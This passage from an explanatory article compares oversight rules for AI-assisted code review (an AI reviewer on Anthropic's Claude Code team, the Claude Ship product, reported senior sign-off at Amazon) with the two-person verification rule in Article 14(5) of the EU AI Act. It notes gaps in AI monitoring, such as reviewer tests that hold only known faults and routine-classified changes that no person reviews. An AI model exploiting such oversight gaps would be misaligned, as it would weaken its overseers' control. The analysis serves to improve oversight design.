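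Fewer rounds could also mean that the reviewer overlooks more. The team therefore tests the reviewer daily on past changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted, and repeats the test whenever somebody alters its instructions, tools or model. This is a sensible safeguard, and few of the organisations in the earlier cases had anything like it. But the test contains only faults that somebody eventually found, so it won't include any that both the reviewer and the staff miss.

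Anthropic is describing its own practice and also sells products based on it. In November 2026 it launched Claude Ship, which can review, fix and approve pull requests under a policy the customer writes. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company using the same merge and revert figures to promote the service. The article also quotes a warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode before they require Claude Ship's approval for merging.

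Anthropic's customer guide, *AI in the PR review loop*, is more cautious than the Claude Code team's own practice. It tells customers to configure their repositories to require a code owner's approval for changes. Customers shouldn't expect the AI reviewer alone to give them the team's results, since many can't test new features on their own employees or switch them off within minutes. Switching a feature off also can't undo a leak of customer passwords.

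### Article 14 and the two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include many systems used in recruitment, credit decisions and biometrics, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. An agent isn't high-risk just because it writes code, so Article 14 doesn't govern ordinary code review at Amazon or Anthropic.

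The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as a tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. This awareness may not help much. In the cockpit experiments, students who expected the aid to make mistakes still followed most of its wrong instructions, and training about such errors helped students but not professional pilots.

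Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system compares faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, Article 14(5) is the only place where the Act sets a number of people.

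The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the protection could be missing where people need it most. How much the exception matters will depend on how many countries use it.

The rule also doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply to remote biometric identification and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These dates are current as of December 2026 and come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems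 already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have separate transitional rules.

### Whether "separately" means independently

The word "separately" suggests that each person must do their own verification, so one signature on behalf of two people shouldn't be enough. But the Article doesn't require the second person to decide without seeing the first person's answer. According to the Act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two can be the person operating the system, automatic log entries could be enough to record the two verifications, and the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay.

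An organisation could therefore argue that it complies if a supervisor sees that an operator has clicked "confirm" and clicks it too. The log would contain two entries whether the supervisor checked independently or copied the operator. A court or regulator might demand more, particularly since both people need the authority to refuse, but the text does not clearly rule out the copying that blinded review prevents.

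Two people who never communicate can still make the same mistake, because the system has returned a face that resembles the person it is looking for. Suppose it produces 50 wrong matches, of which 40 look clearly different from the person and 10 look very similar. Each verifier wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the clearly different faces and 80 per cent of the similar ones, or 20 per cent overall. On average, both would confirm between 6 and 7 of the 50, nearly all of them lookalikes, compared with about 2 if their mistakes were unrelated.

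A stricter procedure could reduce both problems. Each verifier could see the camera image next to several similar faces, without knowing which one the system had picked, and record a choice or "none of these" before seeing any other answer. Verifiers then couldn't copy the system's choice. The organisation could also include cases where the right answer is known to be "none of these" and measure how often each verifier gives it. Article 14(5) allows these steps but doesn't require them.

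### The three rules side by side

The table describes senior sign-off as the Financial Times reported it, although Amazon denies that it introduced such a rule.

| | Senior sign-off, as reported at Amazon | Claude Code team | Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A more senior engineer, if a junior or mid-level engineer made an AI-assisted change | Claude, plus up to two people depending on risk | At least two competent, trained people with authority |
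| What they see | Not reported | The change, the surrounding code and its stated purpose; people can also see Claude's findings | The system's identification; the Article doesn't specify what else |
| Whether checks are independent | The senior didn't make the change but may trust the person who did | Agents start from a fresh context but use the same model | Separate, but not necessarily blinded |
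| Who answers for errors | Not reported | Whoever merged the change usually repairs it; incident reviews examine the process | Mainly the organisations that supply and use the system |
| Evidence for the rule | Indirect, from research on experience and double checks | The company's own before-and-after figures | The Article cites none; the recital refers to the harm a wrong match can do |

Senior sign-off would let the pull request in the running example through, because the senior engineer has already approved it. On the Claude Code team, an AI reviewer might well flag that the report never reads from the folder, and somebody would then have to remove the permission or explain it. But if the reviewer missed this and the classifiers classified the change to the report as routine, nobody else would have to review it.

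A rule modelled on Article 14(5) would require two people to confirm separately that the report needs the permission. If the junior engineer were one of them, the change could no longer go through without the junior's recorded answer, and a no would stop the merge until somebody had looked in the folder.
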